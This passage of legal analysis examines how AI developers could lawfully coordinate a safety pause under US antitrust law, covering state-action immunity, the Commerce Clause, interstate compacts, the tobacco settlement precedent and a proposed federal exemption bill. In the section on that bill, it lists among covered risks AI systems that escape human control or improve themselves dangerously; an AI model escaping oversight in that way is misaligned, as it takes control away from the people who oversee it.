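The preemption argument depends largely on the immunity argument. If California has a clear policy and actively supervises each agreement, the approved agreements do not violate the Sherman Act, so the law does not authorise conduct that violates the Act in every case. A court would also find it hard to judge the supervision in advance. The Ninth Circuit could judge it in Seattle's case because the State of Washington had no role at all. In California, the question under *Ticor* will be how the board uses its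 powers, and there will be no evidence of that until it reviews an agreement.

California has a good case on clear articulation even if a court ignores the declaration. The legislature found that the benefits of negotiated agreements outweigh their "anticompetitive effect". The law authorises companies to bargain as a group and lets the union insist that they do. That is more explicit than the Mississippi trucking law that met the clear articulation requirement in *Southern Motor Carriers*.

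The board's power to reject an agreement should meet the minimum for active supervision, since the dental case requires a power to "veto or modify", not both. The result would then depend on how well the board reviewed the agreement. The state would have a strong defence if the board examined evidence on pay, fares and smaller companies, but if it only checked that the agreement covered the right subjects, Gott's criticism would become accurate in practice.

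### Where the state laws stand in 2026

Massachusetts certified the App Drivers Union on 22 May 2026 as the representative of drivers across the industry, according to the Massachusetts Department of Labor Relations' *Rideshare Driver Unionization*. Alex MacDonald and Rachel Ring of the law firm Littler wrote soon afterwards in *Massachusetts Rideshare Drivers Sign Up for Unionization* (2026) that the new state bargaining laws raised significant questions that no court had tested. CBS News reported in *Massachusetts Uber and Lyft drivers demand better pay, protections* (2026) that the union was still negotiating its first contract in November.

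California's board recognised the Gig Workers Union in September 2026, according to Leathley's *California's Lyft and Uber drivers union is official* (2026). Illinois has also passed a bargaining law for ride-hail drivers, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *Three States Pass Laws Allowing Rideshare Drivers to Form Unions* (2026).

A first agreement in California could take more than a year if the parties disagree. Either side must wait 210 days after the first request to bargain before it can demand mediation. Mediation can take about two months and arbitration another three, and the board's review can add 81 days.

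The lack of a ruling is only weak evidence that the laws are valid. Uber and Lyft had the most obvious reason to challenge AB 1340, but they agreed to support it. There may also be little to challenge until a contract changes what drivers earn or riders pay.

### What the dispute means for AI developers

No court has applied the Seattle ruling to AI, so its effect on safety agreements has to be inferred. But the ruling binds federal trial courts in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters, including the court hearing *Buist v. Anthropic*. A developer that claimed immunity in those courts could not rely on the broader reading of state law that Seattle's district judge had accepted.

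The distinction between fares and referral fees could matter for AI because developers buy and sell in several connected markets. Suppose a state authorised an agency to control when companies release frontier models to the public, and developers then agreed with cloud providers to limit the computing power available for training. The limit would delay new models by restraining the market for computing power. Under the Seattle ruling, a court could find that the legislature had not regulated that market, only the release of models.

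Older statutes would be even less useful. Many states regulate electricity, and large training runs use a lot of it. A utility commission might have power over how data centres connect to the grid, but that would not authorise it to approve a training pause agreed among the data centres' customers.

A city would also make a poor sponsor. If San Francisco let developers negotiate a pause and gave a city official full power to reject or end it, the agreement would fail both tests, since California has no policy of allowing such pauses and the official would not work for the state. A state law authorising cities to approve pauses would solve only the first problem, because a state official would still have to review each agreement.

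The developers would bear most of the financial risk. Gott notes that a 1984 federal law protects cities from antitrust damages. It protects private parties only when a local government directs their conduct, so developers who chose to join a pause would probably not be protected.

AB 1340 is a better model for an AI law than Seattle's ordinance. A legislature could copy its finding that the benefits outweigh the harm to competition, its duty to consider competitive effects, its rule that nothing takes effect without a state order, and its clause that leaves each company in control of its own prices. Legislators should not copy the rule that keeps an expired agreement in force, because it could turn a temporary pause into an indefinite one.

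The voting rule would also be risky in an AI law. Under AB 1340, a company that grows large enough can become bound by terms that others negotiated before it entered the market. If an AI law worked the same way, the two largest developers could block any pause they disliked and, with enough market share on their side, impose one on smaller rivals. The state would need to examine the effect on those rivals especially carefully.

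Ride-hail bargaining has one safeguard that an AI pause would lack. Drivers want higher pay and companies want lower costs, so each side has a reason to challenge the other's figures before the board. Developers who had all agreed to slow down would have no such opponent. A state could give that role to a public advocate with access to the developers' test results and the power to argue against the pause.

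## How far does one state's protection reach when AI firms operate nationally?

A pause that California authorised and actively supervised should be immune from Sherman Act claims anywhere in the country, including claims by customers in other states. State-action immunity rests on an interpretation of what the Sherman Act covers, so it also applies outside the state that adopted the policy. But it is a defence only to federal antitrust law. The Constitution limits how far California can control business elsewhere, and other states and foreign governments have their own competition laws.

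### Most of the raisins left California

In *Parker v. Brown*, the U.S. Supreme Court concluded that the Sherman Act did not apply to a California raisin programme, even though it accepted that the programme had raised prices in other states and reduced shipments to them. One part of California grew almost all the raisins eaten in the United States and nearly half the world's crop. Between 90 and 95 per cent of the state's raisins left California, the Court noted, so people who could not vote there paid most of the higher price.

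A slowdown supervised by California would spread its costs in much the same way. In July 2025 California had 39.4 million of the country's 341.8 million residents, or 11.5 per cent, according to the Census Bureau. If AI subscribers are distributed like the population and a slowdown costs them $100 million in all, Californians would bear $11.5 million and people in other states $88.5 million.

Population probably understates California's share, because Californians use AI more than most Americans do. The state accounted for about 25 per cent of US use of Claude, according to Axios' *California is among the top states for AI use* (2025). At that share, other states' part of the cost would fall to about $75 million. Counting foreign customers raises the share of the cost that falls outside California. Anthropic found that the United States made up 21.6 per cent of worldwide use of its Claude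 app, so California's share of world use was about 5 per cent.

| Measure | Inside California | Outside California |
|---|---|---|
| Raisins in *Parker* | 5–10% | 90–95% |
| US population, 2025 | 11.5% | 88.5% |
| US use of Claude, 2025 | About 25% | About 75% |
| World use of Claude, 2025 | About 5% | About 95% |

Claude is only one product, and use is not the same as spending. Still, by each measure, about three-quarters or more of the cost falls outside the state. Some scholars would deny immunity when outsiders bear this large a share, but the Supreme Court has not adopted that rule.

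*Parker* is less helpful on how a state could supervise a national industry. The raisin growers and packers all worked in one zone of California, so officials could control the crop before it left. AI developers may train their models in data centres in several states. A California office could withdraw its approval of a pause, but it might lack the legal power to inspect a data centre in Texas. The developers could partly solve this problem by agreeing, as a condition of approval, to let the office inspect their work wherever they do it.

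No court has decided whether one state can supervise conduct that takes place mainly in other states. *Southern Motor Carriers* did not settle the question, because the truckers in that case proposed rates for journeys within each state, and each state's commission ruled on its own.

### The Constitution's limits on out-of-state effects

The Commerce Clause gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states. Courts also read it as limiting state laws even when Congress has not acted, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. An industry memo, the American Innovators Network's *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), divides the doctrine into three principles: a state may not discriminate against out-of-state business, regulate beyond its borders, or burden interstate trade excessively.

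California's raisin programme had to pass this test as well as survive the Sherman Act challenge. The Court upheld it partly because the state regulated raisins before packers processed and shipped them, and partly because federal policy supported it. A federal corporation had lent more than $5 million against the 1940 crop on condition that California adopt the programme, and federal agriculture officials had helped to draft it. A California AI pause would probably lack federal support, since President Trump has ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

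Two cases about alcohol prices limit a state's power to regulate beyond its borders. In *Brown-Forman Distillers v. New York State Liquor Authority* (1986), New York required distillers to affirm each month that their prices there were no higher than their lowest price in any other state. Once a distiller had posted its New York price, it could not freely cut its prices elsewhere that month. The Supreme Court struck the law down.

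Connecticut tried a milder version, requiring beer shippers to match prices in neighbouring states only when they posted their own. In *Healy v. The Beer Institute* (1989), the Court rejected that too, because the law interacted with the neighbours' rules. Massachusetts, for example, made brewers fix their prices a month ahead, so when setting a price there they had to consider what they wanted to charge later in Connecticut. The Court held that a state may not control commerce wholly outside its borders, even unintentionally, and may not force a merchant to "seek regulatory approval in one State before undertaking a transaction in another". The Court also told judges to ask what would happen if many states passed similar laws.

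Read literally, *Healy* would be a serious obstacle to a state-supervised pause. If developers could not release a model in Ohio until a California office lifted the pause, a sale in Ohio would depend on California's approval. If every state had such an office, the slowest one could delay a new model's release nationwide.

But the Supreme Court read these cases much more narrowly in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs confined in spaces too small for them to turn around. The state imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost of changing farms fell outside California. The producers estimated that complying would raise farm costs by 9.2 per cent. They argued that the Constitution almost automatically forbids a state law that has the practical effect of controlling commerce in other states.

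The Court refused to recognise such a rule. It read *Healy* and *Brown-Forman* as cases about states deliberately discriminating against outside businesses, and noted that many ordinary state laws change what people do elsewhere. The pork producers conceded that California treated its own farms the same way. But the Court left room for some territorial limits. It distinguished an earlier case about an Illinois takeover law because Illinois had directly regulated outside transactions by people with no connection to the state.

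The producers also relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets courts strike down a law whose burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. They lost on this point too, but the justices gave different reasons. Three thought that courts could not weigh farmers' costs against a moral interest in animal welfare. Four, including two of those three, thought that the producers had not shown a substantial burden. Justice Barrett, the third, thought that they had, because the costs were widespread and fell mainly outside California, but she saw no way to compare those costs with the benefits. The four justices who dissented in part would have let the challenge continue.

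Under *Pike*, courts weigh a law's burden on interstate trade against its local benefits, which could make a worthwhile pause look worse than it is. Suppose a pause costs the country $100 million and prevents expected harm of $500 million, with both spread evenly by population. California, with 11.5% of the population, would receive $57.5 million of the benefit, while the rest of the country would bear $88.5 million of the cost. If a court counted only these two figures, the burden would exceed the benefit, even though the national benefit is five times the national cost. Courts might avoid that result by concluding that they cannot price protection from catastrophe, much as Barrett did with animal welfare.

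### Competing readings for AI laws

Investors in AI companies favour a broad reading of the constitutional limits. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) wrote *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* for a16z, a venture capital firm that backs AI start-ups. They argue that states should regulate harmful uses of AI within their borders and leave the development of models to Congress. They cite a 2025 Eighth Circuit decision as evidence that the older rule survives *Ross*. The court struck down a Minnesota law on drug prices that reached sales between companies outside Minnesota if a consumer in the state eventually got the drug.

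*Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States*, from the think tank R Street Institute, also distinguishes AI from pork, arguing that AI development affects interstate commerce far more directly. By contrast, the Harvard Law Review blog essay *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* describes the federal order against state AI laws as at odds with how dormant Commerce Clause doctrine has evolved.

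A company's ability to treat each state differently may matter more than these general arguments. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* argues that the validity of state internet laws should depend partly on whether online services can reliably tell which state a user is in. A service with that ability can follow California's rule for Californians and another state's rule for everyone else. Perault and Ramaswamy reply that users can easily get around such restrictions and that small developers cannot afford to separate their products by state.

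A delay in releasing a model can in principle apply in only one state, so a rule that developers may not offer the model to Californians would resemble the pork law. But it would do little for safety if people in Nevada could use the model to attack a computer network in Los Angeles. A training pause cannot be limited to one state, because it delays the model everywhere.

The constitutional challenge also differs when developers volunteer. They would have agreed to stop selling in Ohio, and California would have approved the agreement rather than ordered them to stop. That makes the law look less like the ones in *Healy* and *Brown-Forman*. But the developers would need to persuade an antitrust court that the pause was California's own policy and that its officials controlled the terms. A subscriber in Ohio could then use that argument to challenge the approval as unconstitutional.

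After *Ross*, California probably has the better case if it treats all developers alike and supervises only companies that do business in the state. Its position would be weaker if it tried to bind a developer that neither worked nor sold there. No court has applied the dormant Commerce Clause to an AI pause.

### Could Texas or Florida sue?

The attorney general of Texas or Florida could sue under federal antitrust law, or under that state's own, over a pause that California had approved. The developers could plead state-action immunity against a federal claim in a Texas or Florida court, just as they could in California.

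A claim under the suing state's own antitrust law is harder to predict. *Parker* interprets the Sherman Act, so it does not bind Texas courts interpreting a Texas statute. State law can also go further than federal law. In *California v. ARC America Corp.* (1989), the Supreme Court allowed states to award antitrust damages to buyers who could not recover them under federal law. The Constitution also does not generally require a state to set aside its own statute in favour of another state's on a matter that both may regulate.

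However, exemptions in both states' statutes could help the developers. Florida exempts any conduct that is exempt from federal antitrust law. Texas has a similar exemption, except for some insurance activities, and also exempts conduct that a Texas or federal agency has affirmatively approved under its legal powers. The developers would argue that a pause immune under *Parker* is exempt from federal antitrust law and therefore from these statutes.

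The Texas attorney general could reasonably reply that the legislature named Texas and federal regulators as those whose approval counts, and that it would be strange for California's approval to count too by way of the federal exemption. Florida's broader wording would make this argument harder for its attorney general. No court is known to have decided whether either exemption covers another state's policy, and either legislature could amend its statute to exclude such policies.

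A successful suit could affect more than the state that brought it. Damages would compensate that state's residents, and Texas and Florida together have more people than California. A court might also order the developers to stop following the agreement. If Texas won such an order about releases, the developers could comply by offering the model only there, but they could not limit resumed training to one state.

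### California's own antitrust law, and Europe's

California has its own antitrust statute, the Cartwright Act, which forbids competitors from combining to restrict trade. State-action immunity does not cover claims under it. A court would probably read a newer statute authorising pauses as an exception to the older general ban. The legislature could remove the doubt by stating that the Cartwright Act does not apply to an agreement while state officials supervise it and the developers follow its approved terms.

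No American state can exempt an agreement from foreign competition law. The European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition within its market, even if companies make them elsewhere. In the *Wood Pulp* case (1988), American exporters argued that Europe should respect a US law exempting export cartels. The European Court of Justice rejected the argument because US law permitted those cartels but did not require them, so the exporters could have obeyed both legal systems.

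A voluntary pause approved by California would have the same weakness. Under *Southern Motor Carriers*, a state may permit a restraint without compelling it, but in Europe that lack of compulsion would undermine a claim that the developers had no choice. They might instead seek the EU's exemption for agreements that improve products or promote technical progress. To qualify, they would have to show that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit, that the restriction is necessary and that substantial competition remains. They would have difficulty meeting the last condition if every leading developer paused. EU fines can reach 10 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, so a developer would need advice on EU law before signing a California-approved agreement.

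### Compacts between states

Several states could supervise a pause together under an interstate compact, a formal agreement between states. The Constitution requires Congress to consent to compacts, but the Supreme Court does not apply this requirement to all of them. In *U.S. Steel v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978), large companies challenged a compact that Congress had never approved. The compact had created a commission to help states tax businesses operating across state lines.

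The Court upheld the compact 7–2, holding that states need consent only when an agreement increases their political power in a way that may interfere with federal supremacy. The tax compact had no such effect because member states gained no powers they could not have used alone, each could reject the commission's rules, and any could leave at any time.

States could design an AI compact the same way. A shared staff of experts would examine the developers' agreement and test results, and each state's own office would then decide whether to approve the pause. This arrangement probably would not need Congress's consent, and it would spread the cost of expertise that small state offices cannot afford alone. But the other states could not bind a state that rejected the pause or withdrew. A joint commission with power to bind every member would give developers more certainty, but it would look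 much more like the transfer of power for which the Court requires Congress's consent.

Congressional consent could turn an AI compact into federal law. In *Cuyler v. Adams* (1981), a case about a prisoner's transfer from Pennsylvania to New Jersey for trial, the Supreme Court held that consent has this effect if Congress could have legislated on the subject itself. Consent could also answer the dormant Commerce Clause objection, since Congress may authorise state rules that the clause would otherwise forbid, and it could override conflicting laws in states that had not joined. It would not automatically create an antitrust exemption, so the drafters would need to include one covering both state and federal claims.

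Congress has allowed a group of states to restrain competition through an interstate compact before. In 1996 it consented to the Northeast Interstate Dairy Compact, under which a commission of delegates from six New England states set minimum milk prices. The consent expired in 2001 and Congress did not renew it. The dairy commission set the prices itself, whereas an AI commission would review terms that developers proposed.

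Without consent, the developers would still have to show active supervision by a state, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether a joint commission can provide it. The shared-staff design avoids the question if each state's officials examine the evidence and make their own decision, but not if they just sign what the staff recommends. Adding states would also reduce the burden on outsiders only slowly, since California, New York and Illinois, the three states with frontier AI laws, together have about a fifth of the country's population.

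### The 1998 tobacco settlement

In November 1998, 46 states settled with the four largest cigarette manufacturers on common terms, without asking Congress to approve a compact. The states had sued, or were preparing to sue, to recover the cost of treating smokers and to reduce smoking among children. The manufacturers, which had about 98 per cent of US sales, had first asked Congress for a national settlement with an express antitrust exemption, but Congress rejected it that spring. Under the November settlement, the companies agreed to pay about $200 billion over 25 years and received no exemption.

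The companies feared that manufacturers outside the settlement would undercut them, so the settlement let the companies reduce their payments if they lost market share to those manufacturers. A state could avoid losing that money by passing a law that made outside manufacturers pay into an escrow account for each cigarette sold. Smaller manufacturers that joined later owed nothing as long as they did not grow much beyond their 1998 market share. The large companies raised their prices by 45 cents a pack within days, and by a total of 76 cents by early 2000.

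Cigarette wholesalers sued, alleging that the settlement had created a cartel to limit output. In *A.D. Bedell Wholesale v. Philip Morris* (2001), the Third Circuit agreed that the wholesalers had properly alleged an antitrust violation, but held that the companies were immune under Noerr-Pennington. The court reasoned that asking a government to settle a lawsuit is petitioning it, and that the immunity covers harm from what the government then agrees to do.

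The Third Circuit rejected state-action immunity. It treated the settlement as a hybrid restraint because the states had created the arrangement but the companies chose their own prices. The states had clearly articulated their policy through public statements, court approval and legislation. They could also supervise the companies by inspecting their records for seven years and enforcing limits on advertising to children, but they had no power over prices or output, which were the source of the alleged harm. The court said supervision must reach "the conduct that violates the antitrust laws". An AI office that could inspect developers but not change the pause would likewise lack power over the conduct being challenged.

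The Second Circuit ruled differently in *Freedom Holdings v. Spitzer* (2004), in which cigarette importers challenged the New York laws that supported the settlement. It let the case proceed, finding that neither state-action nor Noerr-Pennington immunity justified dismissing it at that stage. The importers lost after a trial, and in *Freedom Holdings v. Cuomo* (2010) the same court upheld the laws because they neither required nor authorised manufacturers to collude on prices. Each manufacturer could still set its own price, even if all had good reason to raise it.

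The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind California's federal trial courts, considered the settlement in *Sanders v. Brown* (2007). It upheld the dismissal of a cigarette buyer's suit against California's attorney general and the tobacco companies. The court found, as the Second Circuit later did, that the state's laws did not compel an antitrust violation. It also agreed with the Third Circuit that Noerr-Pennington protected the companies' part in negotiating the settlement.

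These rulings suggest another way for states to obtain a pause. Suppose several attorneys general sued AI developers for misleading customers about the safety of their models, and the developers settled by promising to delay any model that failed a specified test. The developers could argue that Noerr-Pennington covered the settlement even if no statute authorised the pause and no office supervised it. Their argument would rest on a distinction that Grengs (2014), an FTC lawyer writing in a personal capacity, supports in *Noerr-Pennington's Furtherance Standard for Petitioning Immunity*. Grengs argues that settling with a government completes a petition to it, while a settlement between private parties only ends their requests to the court.

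The Supreme Court has not ruled on the point, and the tobacco comparison is imperfect because the cigarette settlement did not expressly limit output, whereas a promise by rivals to withhold models would. The attorneys general would also need a genuine legal claim against each developer, since opponents could argue that a lawsuit arranged to provide cover for a pause was a sham. The Third Circuit warned that companies cannot immunise a private agreement by asking the government to approve it afterwards. A settlement would therefore not protect an agreement to slow down that developers had made before the states sued.

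## Why can a federal agency not grant this immunity, and can the federal government remove it?

A federal agency cannot give AI developers the protection that a state legislature can, because state-action immunity rests on respect for the states as sovereigns, and a federal agency has only the powers that Congress gave it. Congress has given no agency a general power to suspend the Sherman Act. Congress can exempt a safety agreement from antitrust law, and it can end a state's protection by overriding the state's AI law or narrowing the immunity. The president cannot create an exemption or end a state's protection by executive order alone.

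### Officials who knew about a price-fixing scheme

The reasoning in *Parker* does not apply to a federal agency. Congress created the agency and passed the Sherman Act, so an agency that excused violations on its own authority would be overruling Congress.

The leading case on approval by federal officials is *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940). In the early 1930s, small refiners with nowhere to store surplus gasoline sold it cheaply, which lowered prices across the Midwest. In 1935 and 1936, the major oil companies arranged to take this surplus off the market. Each company chose one or more small refiners and bought the gasoline those refiners could not otherwise sell at a good price.

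The companies argued that federal officials had known about the buying and gone along with it. Under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, the president could approve codes of conduct for an industry, and companies that followed them were exempt from antitrust law. Officials in charge of the oil code had asked the industry to help stabilise prices. But the companies never got formal approval for the buying, and they continued it after the exemption expired in June 1935.

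The Supreme Court reinstated the convictions of 12 companies and five individuals. It held that even if officials had "known of those programs and winked at them or tacitly approved them", this would not have given the companies immunity, because Congress had specified how to obtain an exemption and no other method would do.

AI developers now have a similar relationship with the White House. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that President Trump signed a voluntary accord on 29 September with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX. Each company is to adopt internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

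These steps probably need no immunity, because each company examines its own conduct and remains free to release its models. If the companies also used their meetings to agree on a slowdown, *Socony-Vacuum* suggests that the president's knowledge or signature would not protect them.

### The government's own exemption

The federal government cannot be sued under the antitrust laws, but this does not protect the companies it works with. In *United States Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004), a company that had made mail sacks for the Postal Service accused it of trying to suppress competition in their production. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the Postal Service is part of the federal government and not a separate "person" subject to the antitrust laws. A federal laboratory that delayed its own AI model would be exempt for the same reason, but a private developer that joined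 the delay would not be.

A contract with a federal agency does not usually give a company antitrust immunity. In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), an electricity company defended its refusal to carry power for some towns by pointing to contracts that restricted the service, including one with the federal Bureau of Reclamation. The Supreme Court answered that government contracting officers have no power to grant immunity from the Sherman Act.

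Courts have been more willing to protect a company when the government directs the specific conduct. In *name.space v. Network Solutions* (2000), a company that managed internet addresses under a federal contract had refused to add new endings comparable to ".com" because the National Science Foundation told it not to. The Second Circuit held the company immune for that refusal but declined to exempt everything it did under the contract. An AI developer could use this argument if an agency with authority over its work ordered it to stop. The argument would be much weaker if developers wrote an agreement to pause themselves and an agency merely welcomed it.

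### What federal agencies can offer

The Justice Department and the FTC can tell companies how they are likely to respond to an agreement. This reduces the risk of a federal lawsuit but does not make the agreement legal.

| Tool | What developers would get | What the agency could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department's current intention to challenge a proposed agreement or leave it alone | Sue later if it changes its mind |
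| FTC advisory opinion | The Commission's advice on a proposed agreement, and protection from FTC action while they rely on it in good faith | Withdraw the opinion and require them to stop |
| Guidelines | A general account of how the agencies judge agreements | Challenge a particular agreement |
| Decision not to sue | No federal case for the time being | Bring a case later |

None of these binds a private plaintiff or a state attorney general. The Clayton Act gives injured customers their own right to sue for treble damages, and an agency cannot waive a claim that belongs to someone else. The subscribers in *Buist v. Anthropic* could therefore continue their suit even if the Justice Department said it had no objection to a slowdown. A court might find the Department's reasoning persuasive, but it would not have to follow it.

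Asking for a business review letter could also help plaintiffs prove an agreement, because developers must fully describe any pause they plan. The Department normally publishes its letter and, later, the supporting information, although companies can ask it to keep sensitive material confidential.

Lawyers disagree about how much these limits matter. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. The argument is more convincing for shared research or testing than for a pause.

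### The 2026 inquiry into competitor collaborations

In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked the public what should replace the collaboration guidelines they issued in 2000 and later withdrew. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations* argues that the withdrawal does harm mainly by leading companies that are unsure of the law to narrow, delay or abandon projects. It cites reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were uncertain what they could tell each other about attempts to copy their models.

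The Center, a research group, wants the agencies to restore a "safe harbor" for collaborations among companies with no more than 20 per cent of the market, and to set a limit of 25 per cent for joint research. The Mercatus Center, another research group, asked the agencies to presume that genuine joint ventures in AI research benefit competition if they keep to activities such as research and testing.

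Neither proposal would do much to protect a pause among the leading developers. Those developers together almost certainly have more than 25 per cent of any market a court would consider, and the 2000 safe harbor excluded agreements that are illegal under the per se rule. The International Center for Law & Economics also acknowledges that safe harbors are statements of enforcement policy and not legal immunity. New guidelines could still encourage incident reporting and joint testing by clarifying which exchanges the agencies consider harmless.

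As of early December 2026, the agencies do not appear to have issued replacement guidelines. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) shows contributors still debating in November whether safety cooperation fits within existing law or needs clearer agency guidance.

Only Congress can exempt conduct from federal antitrust law. It can do so expressly in a statute, or by necessary implication when it creates a system of regulation that could not work alongside antitrust suits. Congress can also let officials approve agreements on terms it has set, as the Defense Production Act does for some voluntary agreements between companies on national defence.

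### How federal officials answered the developers

Federal antitrust officials were cautious about AI collaboration even before Amodei requested a waiver. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in April that the division wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" but did not want companies to break the law on information sharing.

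FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson responded more sharply on 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay. He said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. In his view, the regulations would protect established companies from new competitors. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

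Another senior official was less definite that month, and said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. In October the administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", or building an advantage that keeps competitors out. The companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

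The criticism is strongest when an exemption comes with rules that bind outsiders. If only the leading developers paused, smaller ones could catch up, which would reduce the leaders' advantage. But if the law also imposed costly requirements on smaller companies, or let the leaders decide when everyone could resume, a pause could preserve that advantage. Ferguson's comments do not address whether the dangers Amodei described are real.

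### The exemption senators sought in the defence bill

Some senators had already proposed an antitrust exemption, mainly to help American companies resist foreign spying. Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, submitted it on 13 July 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to the Congressional Record. It covered companies that exchange information to coordinate a delay in developing or releasing AI, and companies that share information about security risks. Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* proposed a similar exemption in the House.

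Ten days later, Schiff and Banks introduced a separate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents it chiefly as a defence against Chinese attempts to steal or copy American models, and lists Google among its supporters. But the bill's protection for delays is broader than that purpose suggests, because it would let companies agree to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI to reduce certain risks.

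These risks include help with biological and other weapons, serious damage to critical infrastructure, and AI systems that escape human control. They also include AI that improves itself in ways that create a substantial risk of such harm. An agreement to limit the use of AI agents in designing new models could therefore qualify, even if it did not pause training.

The developers would have to meet several conditions:

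- They must notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing before the delay begins, describing the risk and the scope of the restriction.
- They must act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk, with at most an insubstantial part of their conduct serving other purposes.
- If someone sues, they must prove that they met the test of good faith and exclusive purpose.

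The Justice Department could still seek an injunction if the developers failed to prove this, or if it showed that their agreement was likely to increase the listed risks overall. For example, it might argue that a pause by American developers would let a hostile state take the lead.

State-action immunity requires a state to review and approve a pause, but under the bill developers need only notify the Justice Department. Congress can accept this lower standard because it is deciding the reach of its own statute. The bill would also cover state antitrust laws to the extent that they are consistent with federal law, so it could protect developers from some claims that California's approval would not stop.

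Notice is also faster than approval. According to an argument for the bill in Just Security, collaboration on AI security must be possible at short notice. But the notices would be secret, and no official would have to decide whether a delay was justified. Customers might never learn of the delay, let alone have a chance to argue against it. The bill expressly excludes price-fixing, market division and boycotts only from its protection for information sharing. Developers who also fixed prices during a delay should still lose the exemption, because the price-fixing would serve another purpose.

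Gold (2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier that year. No such exemption appears to have become law by early December.

### How Congress could end a state's protection

Congress can change the result in *Parker* by amending the Sherman Act. It could apply federal antitrust law to agreements between AI developers even when a state authorises and supervises them.

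Congress has withdrawn protection for state-approved price agreements before. In 1937 it exempted contracts that set minimum resale prices for branded goods from federal antitrust law, if state law allowed them. The Supreme Court held in *Schwegmann* that the exemption did not cover enforcing those prices against shops that had refused to sign, and in 1952 Congress extended it to do so. Congress repealed both federal laws in 1975, and companies that relied on the state laws lost their federal protection.

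The other method is to preempt the state's AI law. Republicans in Congress tried this in 2025 with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The version the House passed would have barred states from enforcing most laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models in interstate commerce. The Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1, MeriTalk reported. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the White House failed to get preemption into the annual defence bill in December 2025. It lists Meta, OpenAI and Google among the companies that wanted a federal standard to replace state rules.

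A moratorium like the House's could remove immunity indirectly. Suppose a state had enacted the delay clause described earlier, and its AI Office had approved a pause. A court might decide that the clause survived because it only permits companies to agree. But if the Office could no longer reject the agreement or change its terms, the state would not be actively supervising it. The developers could then face antitrust claims if they continued the pause.

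A narrower preemption law might leave the immunity in place. If Congress replaced only the states' reporting requirements, a state could still approve pauses unless its decisions conflicted with federal law. OpenAI and Google therefore have a reason to check the wording of any preemption law they support, because a broad one could remove an immunity they might later want.

The Schiff–Banks bill contains no clause displacing state AI laws. If Congress passed it, a state could still run its own approval system, and developers could use federal notice, state supervision, or both. But if Congress set national rules for when developers may pause, a court might find that a more permissive state system conflicted with them.

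### Why an executive order is not enough

Without a preemption law, President Trump tried to limit state AI regulation by executive order. Law360's *FTC Focus* (2026) describes the December 2025 order as an effort to ensure a national AI policy framework. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered too burdensome and to restrict some federal broadband money for states that had them.

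The order does not cancel any state law. The Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override conflicting state law under the Supremacy Clause. A president's order has that effect only if it rests on a power granted by the Constitution or Congress.

The Supreme Court applied this limit in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had issued a memorandum telling state courts to follow an international court's ruling on foreign prisoners whom police had not told about their right to contact their consulates. The Court held that the memorandum did not override Texas's limits on repeated challenges to a conviction, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given the president that power. An order expressing a preference for national AI rules would likewise not override state law if no statute supports it.

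Federal agencies, similarly, have only the powers Congress gives them. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Communications Commission could not override states' rules on how telephone companies accounted for ageing equipment. The Court explained that an agency "literally has no power to act" without authority from Congress.

The task force can still ask a court to strike down a state law, perhaps by arguing that the law conflicts with a federal statute or violates the Commerce Clause's limits on state regulation. But the court would decide whether that argument is correct, and the president's order would not be evidence for it. No court appears to have struck down any of the three state frontier laws in such a suit.

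The broadband condition puts financial pressure on states. Broadband Breakfast reported that an earlier draft of the order targeted money left over after states had paid to build networks. A state might repeal or weaken an AI law to keep that money, but the law would remain in force until it did. A state could also challenge the condition in court, since an agency may attach a condition to a grant only if Congress has authorised that condition.

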